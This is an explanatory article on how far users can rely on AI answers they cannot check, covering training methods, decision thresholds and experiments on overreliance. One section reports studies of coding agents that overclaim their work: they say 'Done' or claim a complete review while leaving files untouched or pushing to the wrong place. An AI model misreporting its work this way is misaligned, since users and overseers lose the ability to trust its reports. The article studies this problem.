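# Reliability of AI answers that users cannot check: user judgement and system training

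## What it means that an answer cannot be checked

People ask AI systems questions because they cannot easily answer them alone, and often they cannot easily check the replies either. Most of these systems are large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and produce new text on request. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The review also reports that most experts agree these systems cannot yet avoid false statements with very high reliability.

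In April 2026, Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper he had co-written, *Rhyme and Reason* (Illingworth and Jack, 2018). As he recounts in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), the summary claimed that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. For the paper, Illingworth and Jack held poetry workshops on environmental change with community groups and interpreted the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought. They did not study memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in their text. The summary also had the wrong year. Researchers call a plausible false statement produced by a model a hallucination.

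Illingworth noticed only because the paper was his own. He writes that if it had been someone else's, he could not have known from the summary alone. The summary read like a confident abstract, and a precise percentage looks like a measured result.

One anecdote can't establish how often something happens, and Illingworth adds that he now receives almost no invented references. Instead, he sees summaries that overstate real sources. He cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts, in which most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals.

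### Unverifiable for whom, when and at what cost

Anyone could have checked the 27%, because the paper is free to download. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, or perhaps ten if the reader also reads around it. A reader can spare that for one figure, but thirty figures would take an hour, or five hours with the extra reading, and the reader may well have asked for a summary to save that time.

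An answer is unverifiable for a user when checking it before acting on it would be impossible or take more effort than the check is worth. The same sentence can be verifiable for its author but not for a stranger. This can also change with time, since a parent who cannot confirm a medicine dose at three in the morning can do so once the pharmacy opens. How much effort is worthwhile depends on how the answer will be used. A figure in a grant application deserves more checking than the same figure in a pub quiz.

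Language models have made plausible text easy to produce, but checking it still takes a lot of work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes how this work adds up in science. An author structures an argument once, but each reader or reviewer who wants to verify it must reconstruct it, so even a small difference in the effort of checking adds up across many readers.

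### Five kinds of unverifiable answer

Sometimes users can't practically check an answer because checking takes too much work. For example, lawyers and biomedical researchers use AI tools to extract data from long documents, which is the setting of a user study in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026). These users have the document and are competent to read it, but reading it in full is the work the tool is meant to save them.

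More time would not help a user who lacks the knowledge to check an answer. AI systems can list possible diagnoses, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in specific simulated settings their accuracy can exceed that of physicians, though they lack the consistency that real clinical use requires. A patient can look up every disease on such a list, but only an expert can tell whether the order is sensible or which illness is missing.

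Even experts cannot check a forecast until the outcome is known. The same review presents four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. If someone asks a model which scenario will happen, nobody can check the answer this year. A probability forecast is harder still to check, because a forecast of 70% is compatible with either outcome. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether events that a model puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

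Other questions have no agreed right answer that time could reveal. A student who asks whether an essay should open with the counter-argument wants advice, and two good teachers may disagree about it. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, point out that such writing offers no correctness signal for judging whether a student's reliance on AI is appropriate or excessive. Parts of the advice, such as a date or a quotation, may still be plainly true or false. Shao (2025), in *New Sources of Inaccuracy?*, observes that AI tools often still supply answers when the science is unsettled or the topic has no credible ground truth.

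A model's statements about its own work, such as "I ran the tests", are another case. They matter most with agents, which are models that use tools to do things like open files and run programs, then report to the user. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some software changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared store of code and reported "Done". But the contributor's request for the changes tracked a different copy of the project, so the agent had pushed to the wrong place and the delivery was unfinished.

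Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how far such reports depart from the work. They asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of files in five tasks, ranging from a security audit to vetting mathematical proofs, and compared each final response with the log of the agent's actions. The test was lenient, since a single line unique to a file was enough for that file to count as touched. Even so, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, or a little over half of all runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or failed to disclose the gap. Agents that made false claims missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file.

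Smyth and colleagues used only five file-review tasks, which cannot give a rate for agent work in general, and they had another model sort the final responses into honest and misleading ones. The record of which files an agent opened, however, came straight from the logs. An overclaim contradicts records that the agent already holds, whereas catching a hallucination requires comparing the statement with a source or with the world. A developer with the log can therefore check for an overclaim easily, but a user who reads only the final message has to go through the files again. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, describes a user who found only later that the agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise.

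These obstacles can occur together in one answer. A person approving an agent's review of mathematical proofs has to know both the mathematics and whether the agent opened the proofs.

### Reliability, reliance and confidence

A system's reliability is how dependably it gets things right and how foreseeable its failures are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and limits on the harm from failures. They treat all four as separate from capability. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

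Two systems can be equally accurate but differ in consistency. Suppose each attempts the same ten tasks, ten times per task. The first always solves seven of the tasks and never the other three, while the second solves every task seven times out of ten. Both score 70%. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the share of successful attempts at a task. The first system gets 1 and the second gets 0.16. A user can learn which tasks to give the first system, but can't do this for the second because it fails equally often on every task.

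Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on its answers. Hossain and Nawmi take this distinction from Lee and See's 2004 research on automation. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone short of time may act on a chatbot's answer despite distrusting the chatbot.

Appropriate reliance means accepting each answer that is right and rejecting each one that is wrong. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers. To measure whether a user's reliance is appropriate, experimenters must know which answers were right, so they have to pick questions whose answers they know and the participants do not.

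A model's answer can also include its confidence, which is its estimate, in numbers or words, of the probability that the answer is right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

A model can be well calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers, and it can discriminate without being well calibrated. Suppose a model is right four times in five and reports 80% confidence in every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but the user cannot use its confidence to find the wrong answers. If it instead reports 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, its discrimination is perfect, but a user who believes those numbers will accept nearly every answer, right or wrong.

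### How developers make a model

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, much of it text from the internet. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections so that it gets better at predicting the next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how a base version of Llama 3.1 continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

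Further training, which developers call post-training, turns this model into an assistant. It usually starts with examples of requests and good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores derive from people's preferences. The steps are roughly these:

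1. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. From many such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score.
3. The language model then practises on new requests, and the reward model scores its attempts.

The reward model is usually trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, based on the difference between their scores. If answers A and B have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Truth affects these scores only to the extent that the people choosing can recognise it. Lambert describes this stage of training as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify, and calls its reward at best a proxy for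 the real goal.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that grades outputs against an answer key of known correct answers. Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The program extracts the final number from the model's response and compares it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For code, the key can be a set of tests. A function that should return Fibonacci numbers has to give 55 for the tenth, and any program that passes all the tests earns the reward, however it is written.

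The model tries each problem several times, and training pushes it towards the attempts that succeeded. If all attempts succeed or all fail, there is no contrast to learn from, so many developers select problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use this training successfully, and the rest of the industry soon adopted it.

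### Where the answer key runs out

Lambert compares the prime-number problem with a request to explain opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that one gives up. A program cannot grade the explanation by comparing it with a number, so a person or a model has to judge whether it is clear, accurate, complete and helpful. An economist could still mark the definition right or wrong, which makes the accuracy of such an answer less a matter of judgement than its overall quality.

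Developers can grade some answers in training that users cannot verify, depending on which of the five kinds the answer belongs to. They can pay experts once to write an answer key for medical questions that no patient could check, or to extract the right figures from a sample of long documents. They can grade forecasts after the event, though that is too late for the person who had to act. The agent's own log can serve as a key for statements such as "I ran the tests", but only if the developer compares the final message with the log; a reward for passing the tests does not score the message. Advice and evaluation have no answer key, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts ethical deliberation in the same position. Even where a key could exist, most questions that users ask will never have one, so *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) confines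 verifiable rewards to mathematics and code that are easy to check.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested whether skill carries over from questions with an answer key to questions without one, using small models of three to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training with a checking program alone eventually stopped bringing gains on open-ended requests, whatever the training prompts, and further gains required a reward model. In the other direction, training on chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with a key did. The experiments covered only single replies without extended reasoning, so they do not settle whether the same holds for the largest systems. A better score on an open-ended request also shows only that a judge preferred the answer, not that the answer was true.

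### Two approaches

One response is to leave the judgement to users and help them judge better, through source texts, explanations, warnings and better habits. Illingworth, for example, asks for the original source of every number he intends to repeat and then opens it, because the model can invent sources too. The other response is to train the system so that its answers, and what it says about its own certainty, are reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current techniques lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Shao similarly separates the supply of false statements from the demand side, where people interpret them, but warns that the two overlap, because a vague question makes a hallucination more likely.

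The strongest reason to work on user judgement is that only the user knows what depends on an answer, and so how much checking it deserves. But better training also protects people who never check, which is the strongest reason to work on the system. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), whether users checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots and much less on the answer itself.

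## Deciding whether to use, check or set aside an answer

A user can act on an AI answer, check it first or set it aside. How likely the answer is to be right, what the user stands to gain or lose by it, and how much effort a check would take are better guides to that choice than a general opinion of chatbots. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading AI-generated content, gives its artificial users the same three options. They choose according to their trust, the stakes and how much effort they have left, and they accept everything when nothing is at stake.

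### The reliance threshold

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her lease lets her leave with a month's notice. If the answer is right and she acts on it, she saves £100. If it is wrong, she has to pay £900. Counting £100 as one unit, a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses *L* = 9. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, acting on it is worth, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

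Setting the answer aside is worth 0, so acting is better only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 90% for the tenant. If the chatbot gets 80% of such questions right, acting is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0, an average loss of £100, so she should not act on the answer even though it is probably right.

The same threshold appears in medicine. Pauker and Kassirer derived the probability of disease above which a doctor with no further tests available should treat (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018, *The threshold model revisited*). It is 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Setting *B* to 1 and *H* to *L* gives the tenant's formula. An exam that deducts *L* marks for each wrong answer sets the same threshold for guessing.

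The threshold rises with the stakes, from 9% for a loss of 0.1 to 99% for a loss of 99. Williams (2026) makes the same point about invented citations in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of legal AI. The rate a lawyer can accept in an exploratory memo differs from the rate they can accept in a brief filed with a court.

People do not necessarily use the threshold that the formula gives. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of when doctors would treat suspected tuberculosis. The calculated threshold was about a 2–3% probability of disease, because untreated tuberculosis is so dangerous, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. Thresholds calculated from the doctors' own estimates of benefits and harms were similar to those calculated from published figures, so the gap seems to arise when doctors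 combine the numbers.

The doctors may also care about things the basic formula omits, such as the regret of harming a healthy patient. In a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, adding cost and regret to the formula raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% they gave by intuition. If professionals can be this far from the formula in their own field, a tenant probably can't find her threshold by intuition either.

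### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the tenant can pay an adviser who always spots a wrong answer. The tenant pays *c* whatever the result, and acts only if the answer is right. This is worth 0.8 − *c*, in hundreds of pounds, so the check is worth buying if it costs less than £80.

A check is worth less when acting without it is already worthwhile. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, acting unchecked would be worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, and the adviser would be worth hiring only for less than £45. At a price of £20, the tenant should set aside answers with less than a 20% chance of being right, act unchecked on those above about 98%, and check those in between. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove that the best policy has two cut-offs like these when an easily obtained, calibrated score guides the decision and a more demanding check settles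 it.

Many users who set an answer aside could do the work themselves, rather than go without an answer as assumed so far. If the tenant could reliably work out the answer with effort equivalent to 0.5, she would have 0.5 without the chatbot. If she checks its answer and does the work herself only when it fails, she gets 0.8 − *c* + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9 − *c*. The chatbot then helps only if *c* is less than 0.4. *The Checking Problem* (2026) applies this comparison to regulated firms. A tool that extracts fields from documents is worth using even if staff review everything, because checking a field takes much less effort than finding it. In work that consists mostly of judgement, checking can take nearly as much effort as deciding, and the tool is not worth using.

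Most checks are also imperfect. Suppose the tenant compares the answer with a free online guide and wrongly rejects 10% of right answers. The right answers she still accepts contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If she catches a share *d* of the wrong answers, the rest cost her 0.2 × (1 − *d*) × 9. The check is therefore worth

0.72 − 1.8 × (1 − *d*)

This is positive only if she catches more than 60% of the wrong answers. If she catches half, an answer that passes has an 88% chance of being right, up from 80% but still below her 90% threshold. She should set it aside, as she would have without checking, so the check gains her nothing even though it took no time or effort.

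Catching 60% can be hard because some errors don't show in the answer. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a missing authority. A lawyer can look up the citation, but has to redo the research to find what is missing. If half of the chatbot's wrong answers are wrong only because they omit a clause of the lease, the tenant can catch at most 50% of the wrong answers by checking the statements in them.

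Even a good check can change a decision only within a certain range of stakes. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for AI agents deciding whether to act on stored information. In the tenant's case, a check that passes 90% of right answers and catches 90% of wrong ones can change her decision only if *L* is between about 0.44 and 36. If *L* is lower, she should act even on an answer that fails the check. If *L* is higher, she should set aside even an answer that passes, and would need a better check before acting.

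### Usefulness and truth

An unchecked answer can be useful when a mistake would do little harm. If the tenant asks for search terms to use on a legal website, a bad term wastes a few seconds. A mistake would also do little harm in a rough draft that she will rewrite, or in a list of questions to ask her landlord.

An unreliable answer can also be useful when the user can check it by trying it. A programmer can try a suggested fix for a fault and remove it if it fails. As with the adviser, the value of trying is *p* − *c*, where *p* is the chance that the fix works and *c* is the time and effort of the trial as a fraction of the gain. A fix that works one time in ten is therefore worth trying if *c* is less than a tenth. The trial must expose failure and do no lasting harm. A fix that only hides the error message would pass a careless trial.

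Having more suggestions does not always help, because someone has to test them. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of discovery with AI, shows that when checking a suggestion takes much more work than generating one, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many suggestions people or machines can check.

Even a wrong answer can help someone find the right one. In interviews and observed tasks for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants often treated ChatGPT's answer as a starting point for deciding what to do next.

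However, users can feel helped long before they learn whether the answer was true, if they ever do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people handle false AI answers, describes an experiment in which people chose a car using either a language model or ordinary search. Those who used the language model were more satisfied with the experience even when their decisions were less accurate. Satisfaction is therefore weak evidence about *p*. The stakes can also change after the user has formed an impression, as when a figure that was harmless in a private draft becomes harmful once the draft goes to a client.

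### Suspecting, checking and relying

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it, which studies often conflate. They also distinguish between attempting a check and succeeding at one. For example, a tenant who asks about her lease may suspect the answer is wrong but lack time to check it. She may read the lease but misunderstand it, or she may reject the answer on suspicion alone.

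In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a participant asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, but the participant at first judged its answer correct and found the mistake only after checking sources. Checking did not always help. In 4 of the 30 cases in which participants checked sources, their final answer still agreed with an incorrect answer from ChatGPT.

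People can also become more suspicious of AI without relying on it less. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025) in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements.

To catch a wrong answer by checking, a tenant has to suspect it, try to check it, find the error and act on what she found. If each step happens 90% of the time once the earlier steps have happened, she catches about 66% of wrong answers, just above the 60% she needs. If one step drops to 80%, she catches about 58%, too few to make the effort worthwhile at her stakes.

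Researchers rarely measure these steps separately. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine suspicion. When researchers measure only reliance and see it fall, people may have found errors or simply become warier of everything.

### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Measuring appropriate reliance requires both the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers that they reject. A user who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who rejects everything scores the reverse. A user who decides by tossing a coin scores 50% on both, on average. Someone who switches from accepting everything to tossing a coin would therefore reject half of the wrong answers instead of none, without getting any better at recognising them.

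Whether it is worth rejecting more right answers to catch more wrong ones depends on the stakes. Suppose the tenant accepts 90% of right answers and catches 60% of wrong ones, and her average result is 0. A warning then makes her more cautious, so she accepts only 60% of right answers but catches 80% of wrong ones. Her average result rises to 0.12. If accepting a wrong answer lowered her result by only 1 instead of 9, the same change would reduce her average from 0.64 to 0.44.

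In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people received factual questions with answers from a fictional assistant, and half the answers were wrong. When the answers came without sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%. Explanations also made people accept more wrong answers.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer when it is right by the rate at which they switch when it is wrong. A ratio of 1 means that they follow right and wrong advice equally often. Both rates include only cases where a person's initial answer differs from the AI's, since agreement may have nothing to do with the AI.

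In the experiment, 400 people answered questions before and after seeing AI advice, which the researchers designed to be wrong about half the time. On logic questions from a law school admission test, participants were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% with advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Three changes to how the advice appeared reduced overreliance in at least some settings. Blanchard and colleagues note that these changes generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

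A study that reports only overreliance would count rejecting everything as a success. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 measured overreliance but only eight measured underreliance, the rejection of right answers. About ten used measures like those in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance confuses how often people follow the AI with how well they tell its good advice from its bad. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time and the tenant had no way to check, accepting every answer would be her best policy. The usual definition would still count her acceptance of the wrong 5% as overreliance.

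Guo and colleagues instead compare people with two ideal decision-makers. The first has the same information as the person. The second follows the AI exactly as often as the person did, but on the best occasions. The gap between the two ideals is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the second ideal and the person is the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. This is a fairer test of a decision, but it requires estimating what a perfect reasoner could have inferred. The two rates require only an answer key, and they are enough to calculate what the tenant gains or loses.

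### Unknown probabilities, other people's losses and shared errors

The tenant's calculation assumed an 80% chance that the answer was right, but users rarely know this number. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyses "blind" users, who must decide whether to adopt a system without knowing how reliable it is on the task at hand. Suppose 90% of a user's questions are of a kind that a chatbot gets right 98% of the time, and the other 10% are of a kind it gets right 68% of the time, for an average of 95%. With *L* = 9, accepting every answer is worth 0.5 per question. A user who could recognise the weaker kind and set those answers aside would average 0.72 per question.

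Past experience with an AI tool helps only if the new task resembles the old ones. A lawyer who has found a tool reliable for summarising short documents may not notice that drafting arguments from long ones is a different task. According to Williams, courts increasingly require lawyers to review AI-assisted filings, but lawyers have no error rates for each task to help them judge how much review is enough. Kiyani and colleagues' method deals with unknown error rates by occasionally checking answers it would otherwise accept or reject unchecked. Users can do the same with answers they trust, since otherwise they may never learn that their trust is misplaced.

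The person deciding may also bear only part of the loss from a wrong answer. Suppose an employee of a housing charity asks the chatbot on a tenant's behalf. The employee gains 1 from a right answer and loses 1 from a wrong one, while the tenant loses another 8 if the answer is wrong. With an 80% chance of being right, passing on the answer unchecked is worth 0.6 to the employee. A check that catches every error, but takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.3, would reduce this to 0.5, so the employee does not check. For the employee and tenant combined, passing on the answer unchecked is worth −1.0, while checking it is worth 0.5.

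A more accurate chatbot can make the combined result worse. At 65% accuracy, the employee would do better by checking, and the combined result would be 0.35. Raising accuracy to 80% removes the employee's reason to check and lowers the combined result to −1.0. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, find the same effect in a mathematical model, where better AI can lower the value of some workers' output to their institution even though the workers act rationally. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the pressure to skip checks will grow, and hidden risks will build up, as the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of checking.

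Several answers may contain the same error. If ten tenants ask the same chatbot the same question, there may be a 20% chance that all ten get the same wrong answer. Comparing their answers would then reassure them without revealing the error.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) analyzes a similar problem for scientific papers. Suppose careful researchers get the right result 80% of the time, and everyone else reports whatever the same AI says. If the AI is wrong, most papers will still be right as long as fewer than 37.5% of them rely on it. Above that share, a summary that follows the majority will be wrong whenever the AI is, and everyone who reads it will get the same error.

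## How well people judge answers they cannot check

A tenant who cannot check a chatbot's answer about her lease can only estimate how likely it is to be right from how well written, detailed and confident it is, whether it fits what she already believed, and how accurate the chatbot has been before. In recent experiments, people who had little other information asked for answers and accepted most of the wrong ones. They judged better when mistakes cost them money, when they already knew something about the subject, or when someone told them afterwards which answers had been wrong.

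### Why the usual cues are weak

A cue is evidence that an answer is right only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 80% of lease questions right, which is four right answers for every wrong one. A tenant who acts only on answers that are at least 90% likely to be right needs odds of nine to one, so a cue would have to be at least 2.25 times as common in right answers as in wrong ones. If 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones sound confident, a confident tone raises the probability only from 80% to about 81%.

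A person's clear explanation of tenancy law is some evidence that they know the subject, because someone who had never studied it would struggle to write one. A language model writes fluently whether or not the content is right, since it has learned to produce plausible text on almost any subject. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reports that a literature review no researcher has verified can therefore be hard to tell from a verified one, and that it can have citations too.

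Precise details are weak evidence for the same reason, as with the invented 27% in the summary of Illingworth's paper. Details can also be wrong when the conclusion is right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), language models discussed whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real one. Even when defending the right answer, the models repeatedly got the height of Mount Everest wrong. One put it at about 0.15 mm on this scale, nearly four times the correct figure.

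Some features of the text did differ between right and wrong answers. The odds that a model used mathematics were about 2.6 times as high when it was defending a right answer. But a user would have to know about this pattern to benefit from it, and the researchers found it in models they had instructed to persuade.

Human advisers often reveal how much they know. Jones and colleagues describe an older study by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people guessed the dates of historical events with help from advisers, who each gave a year and a range. Participants learned which advisers to rely on without being told the right answers. An adviser whose range runs from 1100 to 2020 clearly does not know the date, and one who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is clearly guessing. A chatbot that gives a single answer with a fluent argument gives fewer signs of how much it knows.

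When a chatbot agrees with what a user already believes, how far the user can trust the answer depends on how reliable the belief was. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study first answered hard two-choice questions alone, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If a chatbot that is right 80% of the time agrees with one of these answers, and the chatbot's mistakes are independent of the participant's, the probability that the answer is right rises from 55% to only about 83%. It rises even less if the chatbot tends to side with the user.

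Past experience would help if users knew which of the earlier answers were right. For answers they could not check, they usually don't.

### Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

People with no good way to judge whether an answer is right can decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether they still do this when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or write that they did not know. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

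In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. They were 35% and 1% in the last experiment, where the advice appeared on screen without anyone asking for it, much as AI summaries do in search results.

Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Those with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would have got right alone. AI also raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

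Three of the experiments also tested the effect of payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. At these stakes, a person should answer only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. The table shows the results of the second of these experiments, in which the researchers reminded participants of the payment at every question.

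| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

On these figures, the average paid participant lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. A participant who declined every question would have lost nothing.

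Payment still helped a little. When money was at stake, participants with AI asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 otherwise, and got more answers right. Payment made no real difference to the share of right answers among participants without AI, so the improvement probably came from following the AI less often.

The mistake seems to be in people's confidence more than in how they acted on it. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI reported an average of 73.5, but only 17% of their answers were right. Someone that confident should answer at these stakes.

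The design isolates the effect of wrong advice and does not measure ordinary use. If the AI had usually been right, answering more questions would have been sensible. The researchers tried three newer models, including GPT-5.5, which often got the easier film questions right but all failed on the hardest one. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. The sums of money were also small, and the researchers did not record whether participants looked for answers elsewhere.

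### Following right and wrong advice

An experiment on whether people can tell good advice from bad needs to include both. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used reasoning questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

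In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

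At these rates, an answer that a person accepts is only slightly more likely to be right than the chatbot's answers overall. If the tenant judged answers as these participants did, and the chatbot were right 80% of the time, about 82% of the answers she accepted would be right.

People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answers were right and 31.5% when they were wrong. Chatbot users were also more confident (77.0% against 65.3%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to receive more wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny.

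The term "cognitive surrender" describes a mental process, but the experiment mainly records which answers people gave. A participant who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would look the same in the results as one who copied the answer. The questions are also designed to mislead. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw describes the experiments as a clean demonstration rather than a complete account of how people use AI.

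### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

A user who talks to the same assistant repeatedly might learn to discount its advice. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, discussed five of them with an adviser, and then answered those five again. In most of the experiments the adviser was a language model, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it.

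In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, while others learned the answers only at the end.

The table compares assistants that had been right in all four earlier conversations with assistants that had been wrong in all four. The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students, who discussed a question they had been unsure about. The last two rows come from an experiment that randomly assigned students to receive feedback or no feedback. In that experiment, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for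 the wrong answer.

| Fifth question | Switched after four right answers | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to discount the bad assistant, though most still followed it on questions they were unsure about. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

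Participants sometimes rejected the assistant's wrong answers without becoming warier of the assistant itself. In the first four conversations of the randomised experiment, students without feedback who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But students who had seen only wrong answers were no more resistant in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

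People also relied on the assistant before it had established a good record. In the fourth experiment, which recruited adults online, 83% switched when the model disagreed with them in the first conversation, compared with 50% when the adviser was another participant. Trust in the model started high, and feedback about its errors lowered that trust.

Outside a laboratory, feedback is often late, unclear or absent. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a job application and is turned down cannot tell whether the advice was to blame. However, five short conversations cannot show what people learn over months, and the participants had no money at stake. A model told to argue for a falsehood may also be more or less persuasive than one that gives a wrong answer by mistake.

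### Whether true claims persuade better

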